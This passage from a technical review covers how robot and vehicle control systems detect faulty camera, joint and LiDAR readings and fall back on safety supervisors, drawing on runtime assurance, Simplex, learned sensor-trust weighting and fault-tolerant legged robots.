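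That network also learned to classify whether its inputs belonged together, using mismatched examples in which the hand positions were at least six centimetres apart. This directly rewards recognising conflict, which ordinary imitation training does not do. But the final detector used the reconstruction errors instead of this classification. Its designers assumed that the robot's measurements of itself were always available, and the detector could not reject them.

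*ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) made the opposite choice, using an overhead camera to check the joint encoders of a factory robot. A learned model estimated the joint angles from video, and a statistical test compared them with the reported angles. On data from a real robot in which old encoder readings replaced the current ones, the method raised alarms earlier and more often than three alternatives, including when the hand was less than a centimetre from where it should have been.

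The residual there is again a disagreement between camera and joints, but the researchers attribute it to the encoders because the robot's controller has no control over the overhead camera. Someone who falsifies the controller's data therefore can't alter the video in the same way.

It may be sensible to distrust a cheap robot's joint sensors even without an attacker. In *Fiducial Exoskeletons*, Smith, Van Hoorick and colleagues (2026) fitted printed markers to each segment of a 100-dollar arm and estimated its pose from a camera image. This cut the error in the hand's position by about two thirds and in its orientation by about three quarters, compared with using the joint encoders alone. A monitor that treated those encoders as exact would have to tolerate larger mismatches with the camera or raise more false alarms.

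It is still unclear how either 2026 system would behave when the joint readings are wrong and the camera is right. Wang and colleagues' method would expect the robot in the wrong part of the image, leaving the real gripper outside that region. The software could then hide the gripper from the policy, removing the correct evidence. ActFovea corrects for delay by shifting the picture towards the position that the joint readings indicate, so it could make an accurate picture wrong.

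ActFovea also has a third source of evidence, the commanded actions. If a joint encoder froze, the camera image would still change in line with the commands while the joint reading stayed the same. In principle, that pattern could identify the encoder as the faulty sensor. But ActFovea's rules have no category for a faulty joint sensor. They treat disagreement between actions and joint readings as evidence that the actions were altered, so the software might try to correct a policy that was working properly.

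Faults in the joint sensors matter because the motors' controller uses the same joint readings as the policy. In the control experiment by Cui and colleagues, two centimetres of noise in the controller's own estimate halved OpenVLA-OFT's success, but noise below five millimetres caused no measurable harm. A monitor for joint faults would therefore need to detect errors of a centimetre or two, which may be smaller than one cell of the image encoder's grid.

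### If the calibration is out of date

Predicting where the robot should appear also requires knowing where the camera is. Wang and colleagues showed that their score also detects a knocked camera. For views rotated by three degrees, the AUROC was 0.849 with OpenVLA's features and 0.875 with π0's, and by five degrees it was about 0.95 for both. They present this as an additional use for the test, and an operator would want to know that the camera had moved. But a patch and a loose camera mount both affect the same score, so it can't distinguish between them, and hiding parts of the picture won't correct the calibration.

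Stored calibrations can be badly wrong. *CtRNet-X* (2024), which presents a method for estimating a camera's position from images of the robot, compared the robot's predicted outline with its outline in the picture for ten randomly chosen recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. The average overlap, where 1 is perfect, was 0.02 with the calibration supplied in the data set and 0.84 after re-estimation. Ten recordings can't establish how common the problem is, but a consistency monitor using the supplied values would have raised alarms about accurate pictures.

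Automatic recalibration reduces this problem. *Checkerboard No More* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the camera position that best fits depth images of the arm in many poses. On a real robot, it brought 76 percent of 25 camera placements within two centimetres of the correct calibration, compared with 40 percent for a routine with a printed checkerboard. But the method assumes the joint angles are correct, so it could mistake a joint error for a camera movement.

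Using many poses helps because a single wrong camera position will rarely explain all of them. A constant error in the base joint is an exception, because turning the whole arm about its base changes its appearance in the same way as moving the camera around the base in the other direction. If the method used only images of the moving arm, it could absorb the joint error into the camera position and leave a small residual, even though the robot would have the wrong positions for the table and its objects.

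### Disturbances chosen in advance

ActFovea received no input identifying the disturbance, but Yu and colleagues designed its categories and repairs around the disturbances they tested. For example, its overlay detector requires a new region whose position and extent stay stable. The visual disturbances affected both cameras in the same way, so the tests don't show whether ActFovea can identify one bad camera and keep using the other.

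That ability could be valuable because a robot doesn't always need to stop when a camera fails. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 finished most tasks using its wrist camera and joint data when a generic stand-in replaced the frozen scene image. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark of faulty visual evidence, tests policies with one camera out of date and the other current. Across delays, freezes and replays, π0 completed 33 percent of tasks when the scene camera was affected and 21 percent when the wrist camera was, compared with 92.5 percent normally. These tests used no monitor, but they include the one-camera cases missing from ActFovea's evaluation.

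Testing disturbances one at a time can also miss the worst cases. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, ran π0.5 in simulation under combinations of processing delay and a moved scene camera, with 200 runs per condition. They counted a safety violation when the robot moved a bystander object more than two centimetres or pressed on something other than the target with over 150 newtons of force.

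| Scene camera | No delay (%) | 400 ms delay (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual position | 4.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Moved by 60 degrees | 21.5 | 58.5 | 37.0 |

Combining delay with camera movement added 33.5 points more than the two separate effects would predict, with a 95 percent interval of 25 to 43. A camera moved by 60 degrees is an extreme case, and the experiment covered one policy without a monitor. Still, testing a monitor separately for delay and camera movement would miss the condition in which this policy was most dangerous. The combination might also cause errors in the monitor, because a moved camera and a late image both make the gripper appear away from where the joint readings would place it.

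### When the false evidence concerns an object

A camera image can show the robot correctly while misrepresenting the objects it is meant to handle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss attacks on how a policy perceives objects. If the image shows the gripper in the right place but the bowl in the wrong place, D stays near zero. ActFovea might react if the change appeared suddenly, since it checks for new regions in the image, but its comparison of gripper and joints would find nothing wrong.

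*LIBERO-VPro* tests several conflicts of this kind by altering one camera's evidence about an object while leaving the other camera's view accurate. π0.5 normally completed 97.2 percent of tasks. Its completion rate fell to 79.2 percent when the views conflicted about the number of objects, 74.3 percent for an object's state, 56.8 percent for whether the object was there, and 52.5 percent for its position. The higher scores for number and state don't necessarily mean that the policy resolved the conflict, because a false number or state can leave the target's location unchanged.

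In the benchmark's real-arm trials, the target was hidden from the scene camera but not from the wrist camera. π0.5's successes fell from ten in ten trials to three on a pick-and-place task, and from ten to none on a task that required moving a box. The joint angles couldn't have exposed this conflict. Comparing the two camera views could have, but only with an estimate of the target's position from each.

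Accurate sensor readings can still lead to a false conclusion about an object, as in the cup experiment by Li and colleagues. A check on the robot's position would have passed because the camera and joint sensors gave matching positions for the gripper. To detect the mistake, a monitor would have needed to check whether the cup moved with the gripper, much as ProbeAct does.

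## How hybrid systems combine a learned policy with explicit checks

ActFovea tests both the images π0 receives and the actions it outputs. Engineers can also build a check into the network itself, or add a supervisor that hands control to a simpler controller. A check's position determines what information it can use, and therefore which faults it can detect.

| Place of the check | What it can detect | Can it name the faulty sensor? | Failure it can share with the policy |
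|---|---|---|---|
| On the readings, before the policy | Readings that conflict with each other or with a model of the robot | Yes, with enough redundancy | False readings that all agree |
| Inside the network | Damage or gaps like those in its training data | Only if designers train an output for it | The same inputs and the same training data |
| On the actions, after the policy | Commands that would break a limit on speed, force or distance | No | The same false estimate of where things are |
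| In a supervisor | A robot that is close to an unsafe state | Usually not | The same sensors, if the monitor or the backup controller uses them |

### The Simplex architecture

The supervisor idea comes from factories. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe plants that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority output, but the copies share every design error. Voting also makes upgrades difficult, because a new version has no effect until a majority of the computers run it, and at that point any bug in it brings the system down.

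Sha and colleagues' solution, Simplex, pairs the new program with a different one that engineers already trust. The two can give different outputs as long as both keep the machine within its requirements. Sha and colleagues call this analytic redundancy, but here the redundancy is between controllers, not sensors. They compare it to the oxygen mask on an airliner, which works less well than a pressurised cabin but keeps passengers alive.

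The designers first sort the machine's possible states. Operational states are those the job requires, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states are everything else. In each control cycle:

1. The new controller computes a command and passes it to a safety unit, which handles its communication with the rest of the machine.
2. The safety unit compares the machine's measured state with the boundary of the operational states.
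3. If the state is inside the boundary, the command goes through.
4. If not, the trusted controller takes over and brings the machine back.

Crenshaw (2008) gives a similar summary of a later paper by Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, in which the system switches between a high-assurance part and a high-performance part, and so keeps the safety of the first and the features of the second.

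In a demonstration, the 1995 team let audience members rewrite the program that balanced an upside-down pendulum and insert any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. In a version with three computers, two check the one in control. If that computer breaks the rules, the other two replace it within two sampling periods of the violation becoming detectable, which is 0.1 seconds at 20 checks a second.

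This idea works better for sorting a list than for controlling a robot. Suppose a fast but untested program sorts a list. A simple checker can confirm that the items are in order and that none are missing, and otherwise call a slow program that someone has proved correct. The checker has the whole list, so it can't be wrong about the result, whereas a robot's safety unit has only sensor readings. Sha and colleagues state that the machine's states must be observable, an assumption that a frozen camera can break.

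### Runtime assurance

Engineers now call the general method runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a turn in May 2016. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was a person, but it could equally be a neural network, because the monitor doesn't depend on how the commands are produced.

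*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the basic switch as a formula:

u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in the safe set, and u_act = u_b otherwise.

Here u_des is the command the main controller outputs, u_b is the backup command, and u_act is the command the motors receive. φ(x, u_des) is the state a model predicts one step after the current state x.

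The safe set has to be smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Suppose a gripper moves at speed v towards a box at distance d and can slow down by at most a. It can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

A gripper moving at 0.3 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, needs 4.5 centimetres to stop. If it is only 3 centimetres from the box at that speed, it can no longer avoid a collision.

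Calculating the safe set in advance becomes very hard for a robot with many joints. Some systems therefore simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

A filter can also adjust a command instead of replacing it, by choosing the command closest to u_des that keeps the robot in the safe set. This usually gives smoother motion than a switch. Sources disagree about which design is more prone to rapid switching back and forth ("chatter"). Hobbs and colleagues associate it with Simplex, whereas *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes it to filters and recommends Simplex for robots with little computing power. That paper also stresses that Simplex's performance is limited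 by its switching rule. A rule based on too small a safe set will interrupt the main controller unnecessarily.

### An action filter that uses the false state

The formula can fail when x is wrong. Suppose the scene camera supplies the distance between gripper and box, and its reading freezes at 20 centimetres while the policy commands 0.3 metres per second towards the box. With 20 checks a second, the filter predicts a distance of 18.5 centimetres after the next step. That leaves enough room to stop, so the filter allows the command. At the next check the camera still gives 20 centimetres, so the filter gets the same result. It keeps allowing the command until the gripper hits the box after 0.67 seconds.

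The filter's mathematics is correct, but it applies to the state that the filter receives. A safety margin can compensate for errors in that state only when they have a known limit. If the distance may be wrong by up to 2 centimetres, the filter can brake 2 centimetres earlier. When a camera freezes, however, the error keeps growing as the arm moves, so a margin wide enough to cover it would prevent the gripper from reaching the box.

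A filter with a different source of information does protect the robot. If it calculates the gripper's position from the joint angles and takes the box's position from a stored map, it will brake in time. However, it won't detect the camera fault, and it will fail if someone has moved the box.

Some limits don't depend on the faulty sensor's readings. When Suh and colleagues froze the scene camera, π0.5 often drove a joint beyond its speed limit. The encoders were working, so a simple cap on joint speed could have prevented that, but the arm would still have moved more slowly to the wrong place. In the ActFovea tests, limiting and smoothing every action also lowered π0's success even on undisturbed tasks.

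Auto GCAS depends on its inputs in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues note that with a failed inertial navigation system, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has a fault, and separate monitors have to find that fault before the system can check the aircraft's actions. A sensor fault therefore leaves the pilot without protection against hitting the ground.

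### Learned trust weights in driving

Some driving networks learn to give a damaged sensor less influence. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, damaged camera images and LiDAR scans in 13 ways during training. These included darkness, mud on the lens and a missing wedge of laser points. Because software added the damage, it could also record where the damage was, in a mask M that runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (destroyed). The network learned to predict an uncertainty V for each small region, with the target

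log V = log V_clean + αM.

With α = 3, a destroyed region should get about 20 times the uncertainty of a clean one. The network multiplies each region's features by exp(−ηV), where V is the region's uncertainty and η is a learned constant, so that uncertain regions count for less. It also assigns the camera and the LiDAR weights that sum to 1, based on how uncertain each is.

The researchers tested this in the CARLA driving simulator on 36 routes. The table shows driving scores out of 100, which combine the distance completed with penalties for infractions. TransFuser is an earlier network that uses attention to combine data from the two sensors.

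| Damaged input | Equal weights | TransFuser | Uncertainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

Scores varied by five to seven points across the three repeat runs, so no single gain over TransFuser is certain, but all three differences are in the same direction.

This network computes each uncertainty from a single sensor's data and compares only the uncertainties, so it doesn't check one sensor's data against the other's. A sharp image from five seconds ago is undamaged, and none of the 13 training faults was a frozen or late image, so the old image would presumably keep its full weight.

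An alarm based on the trust values would also respond more to some faults than to others. The LiDAR's share of trust fell by 0.47 when its signal was lost completely, but the camera's fell by only 0.11 when the same happened to it, and by 0.02 when part of its lens was covered. The network also outputs an overall uncertainty about its planned path, which Tao and colleagues suggest passing to a safety controller. That uncertainty could serve as an alarm, but you can't tell from a single number which sensor is at fault.

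TrustGate is simpler. It belongs to Grace-BEV, an add-on for object detectors that Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) present in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* The detector processes the camera images in two ways, once with depth information from the LiDAR and once without it. TrustGate then sets a weight α from the LiDAR features:

image features = α × (version with LiDAR depth) + (1 − α) × (version without).

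A later stage adds the LiDAR's own features, again with learned weights. The researchers scored detection from 0 to 100 by mean average precision (mAP). When the LiDAR failed completely, three standard detectors fell to 0.0, although the cameras still worked. With Grace-BEV they scored between 32.8 and 34.7, compared with 68.3 to 69.3 when both sensors worked. A detector trained on cameras alone scored 32.6, so Grace-BEV recovers roughly the performance that cameras can provide. It added 0.05 milliseconds to one detector's processing time of 40.76 milliseconds.

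Training on missing sensors was necessary but not enough. Without training examples of missing LiDAR, the same design scored 5.2 after a LiDAR failure. With those examples but without the add-on, the detector scored 12.1, and its score with healthy sensors dropped from 66.9 to 56.1. These scores measure object detection, and no car used the detector's output to drive.

The researchers warn that the weight α is not a calibrated estimate of the LiDAR's reliability, because training adjusts it only to improve detection. With no LiDAR data at all, the average α fell only from 0.81 to 0.49, which could be misread as a sign that the missing sensor was still about half reliable.

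A policy can rely less on a faulty sensor without reporting the fault. A car that shifts its reliance to the cameras after a LiDAR failure may drive well enough for a while. But without a separate alarm, nobody would send the LiDAR for repair, and a later camera fault could leave the car with no backup.

### Dropping sensors during training

Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, applied sensor dropout to a real robot with two arms. Its policy receives an instruction, three camera images and the currents in the motors, which indicate contact. At each training step, software measures how the policy's attention divides among these three kinds of input. In the next step it blanks the kind with the largest share in some of the examples. A small bonus also rewards an even division:

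loss = task loss − λH(p),

where p lists the three shares, λ sets the size of the bonus, and the entropy H is highest when the shares are equal.

The robot attempted six tasks, such as standing up a bottle and pulling out a plug, five times each. In the vision-loss trials, each new block of actions had a 10 percent chance of being computed without any camera image.

| Training | Successes, normal | Successes, vision loss |
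|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout, no bonus | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The difference under vision loss is far too large to be chance, and is probably related to smoother motion. When a block computed without images arrived, the ordinary policy's commands jumped by 3.1 times their usual change, compared with 2.3 times after targeted dropout.

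However, the policy with targeted dropout failed to grasp the zipper tab in all five normal attempts at closing a bag, whereas the ordinary policy closed the bag three times. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may make precise grasps harder. They also caution that the two dropout versions differ in the bonus as well as in the choice of input, so it is unclear which difference explains the poor result for random dropout.

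All of this concerns missing images, which are easy to recognise because the input is blank. The policy also has no direct reading of its joint angles, so if an image shows the arm in the wrong place, the policy has little to check it against.

Another option is to fill in the missing data. In *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*, Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026) search a library of demonstrations for moments that match the inputs still available, and use them to reconstruct the missing camera's features. The method starts from a missing input, but a frozen camera keeps sending an image, so something else would first have to detect the fault and discard that image.

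### Legged robots that estimate their own faults

Walking robots provide the clearest examples of learned policies that identify a fault. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, worked with a four-legged robot that carries an arm. A small network receives the last five sets of leg readings, which cover 0.1 seconds, and outputs a fault probability for each of the 12 leg joints. In simulation the researchers choose which joint to weaken, so they can train these outputs directly:

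loss = (1/12) Σ (f̂_j − f_j)²,

where f̂_j is the predicted probability for joint j, and f_j is 1 if that joint is faulty and 0 if it is healthy. In the test that the researchers show, the network settled on the correct joint about 0.05 seconds after each fault.

The leg policy uses these probabilities to adjust its gait. Another module changes the body's posture so that reaching with the arm doesn't shift weight onto the weak leg. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs in which the robot stayed upright after one joint lost all its torque, averaged over six joints.

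| Version | Stayed upright (%) |
|---|---|
| Earlier policy without fault handling | 29.4 |
| No fault estimate for the legs | 52.5 |
| No posture adjustment | 70.3 |
| Full system | 80.8 |

Zhong and colleagues ran 180 trials on the real robot with one of its joints weakened or locked. In each trial, the robot had to pick up an object and put it on a table. It stayed upright in 164 trials and completed the task in 139.

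A policy can also adapt without explicitly identifying the fault. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68-kilogram four-legged robot to keep walking when a motor loses power. During training, a second network receives the true condition of every joint and condenses it, along with other information, into 32 numbers. The policy learns to reproduce those numbers from its recent readings. Adding one earlier reading to the current one gave most of the benefit, and longer histories helped little more.

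When a knee lost power, the robot often switched to walking on three legs. The 32 numbers evidently reflect the fault, but the policy has no output that reports it. An engineer could train a probe on those numbers to detect the fault, with the limits described earlier.

Both projects study motor faults, with joint sensors that work normally apart from ordinary noise. A stuck encoder would look much like a locked joint, because in both cases the reading stops following the commands. The network in *FT-WBC* might then identify the right joint but mistake the encoder fault for a motor fault, and the robot would compensate for a leg that works. Training could include simulated encoder faults, and the body's tilt might help distinguish the two cases. Faults may also be easier to detect quickly in legs, since a weak motor in a weight-bearing joint has an almost immediate effect, unlike a camera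 that freezes while an arm is waiting.

### What to do after an alarm

A table-top arm has the simplest response, which is to stop. Moving at 0.3 metres per second, it can stop in 0.3 seconds, over 4.5 centimetres, using only its joint sensors and motors, so a camera fault doesn't prevent this. Stopping isn't always harmless, though, because an arm that halts while pressing on something may keep pressing.

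A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes five seconds and 75 metres to stop. It has to steer during that time, so its backup controller needs some view of the road. Stopping in a fast lane can also cause a crash. A walking robot will usually fall if it loses power, and it must actively balance even to stand still. Hobbs and colleagues say the equivalent of stopping is circling for an aeroplane and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. In each case the backup must keep working after the fault, so it cannot depend on the sensor that failed.

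Scaling back the task is often safer than stopping or continuing unchanged. In the hardest trials by Zhong and colleagues, a robot with a locked joint had to reach a table 90 centimetres high. It stayed upright in 14 of 20 attempts but placed the object in only nine, because the posture module limited how far its body could tilt.

The supervisor also needs a rule for ending the alarm. Some systems return control to the learned policy as soon as the warning condition clears. Others "latch", keeping the backup in charge until a separate condition holds, such as a human reset. A frozen camera is a good reason to latch, because otherwise the policy would regain control with the same old picture whenever the arm passed through the position shown in it. A better test for returning control would be to require a run of pictures that change as the arm moves.

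### False alarms, delay and cost

Pilots' reactions shaped Auto GCAS as much as physics did. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. To find out when an intervention would feel justified, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. The designers then set the system to intervene with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Hobbs and colleagues observe that lift doors are at the other extreme, since a false alarm delays people by a few seconds and a missed person could be hurt.

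Several checks together raise more false alarms than one. If five independent checks each stop 1 percent of healthy jobs, together they stop about 4.9 percent. Requiring two checks to agree would sharply reduce false alarms, but it would miss any fault that only one check can detect.

The arm keeps moving while the system detects a fault and responds. In the earlier example of a camera that froze during a movement, the arm travelled 15 centimetres before the missing motion clearly exceeded the camera's noise. At 0.3 metres per second, replacing the controller in 0.1 seconds adds 3 centimetres and braking adds 4.5, for a total of 22.5. Slowing to 0.1 metres per second reduces the total only to 16.5 centimetres, because the mismatch depends on how far the arm has moved. With a fixed threshold, a slower arm still travels 15 centimetres before detection, but takes longer to do it. A more precise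 camera estimate, or a test for repeated frames, would help more than a lower speed.

Extra sensors cost money, need calibration and wiring, and can develop faults of their own. On a 100-dollar arm, a second encoder for every joint would be a large part of the price. The extra software can add very little computing time. TrustGate takes 0.05 milliseconds, but that figure covers a weight inside an existing network. An independent check also needs its own processor and power supply to keep working if the main computer fails.

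### Standards and industry practice

ASTM's aviation standard F3269-21 (2021) describes this arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to verify completely in advance. A safety monitor checks the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function isn't working correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function.

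The appendices work through several examples, including Auto GCAS and a machine-learning autopilot. The autopilot example separates assured from unassured data and adds an input manager to the monitors, the recovery function and the switch. The separation matters for false readings because a monitor that runs on unassured data can fail together with the function it is meant to check. Another appendix covers timing and latency.

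Standards for industrial robots focus on stopping. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required by default that no single fault disable a safety function such as a protective stop. Many collaborative arms have two encoders in each joint and compare their readings. Camera monitors such as ActFovea rely on this check being in place. The focus on stopping is a poor fit for robots that have to balance, and in 2025 an ISO group was still drafting a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1.

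Developers of learned controllers also describe combining them with separate safety systems. Google DeepMind said in March 2025 that its new Gemini Robotics models could work with low-level safety controllers specific to each robot. It listed collision avoidance, limits on contact force and the stability of mobile robots as established safety measures. In January 2026, NVIDIA described a driving system for Mercedes-Benz that runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a conventional safety stack. A parallel stack can catch the network's mistakes, but if both use the same cameras, misleading images can cause errors in both.

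Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has described a design in which one subsystem uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and LiDAR, and each builds its own complete model of the road. The company argues that it can then test each subsystem to a much lower standard than the whole. If each made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, independently and for one hour at a time, both would be wrong at the same time about once in 100 million hours. But if 1 percent of those errors had a shared cause, such as heavy snow or a wrong map, the subsystems would fail together about once in a million hours.
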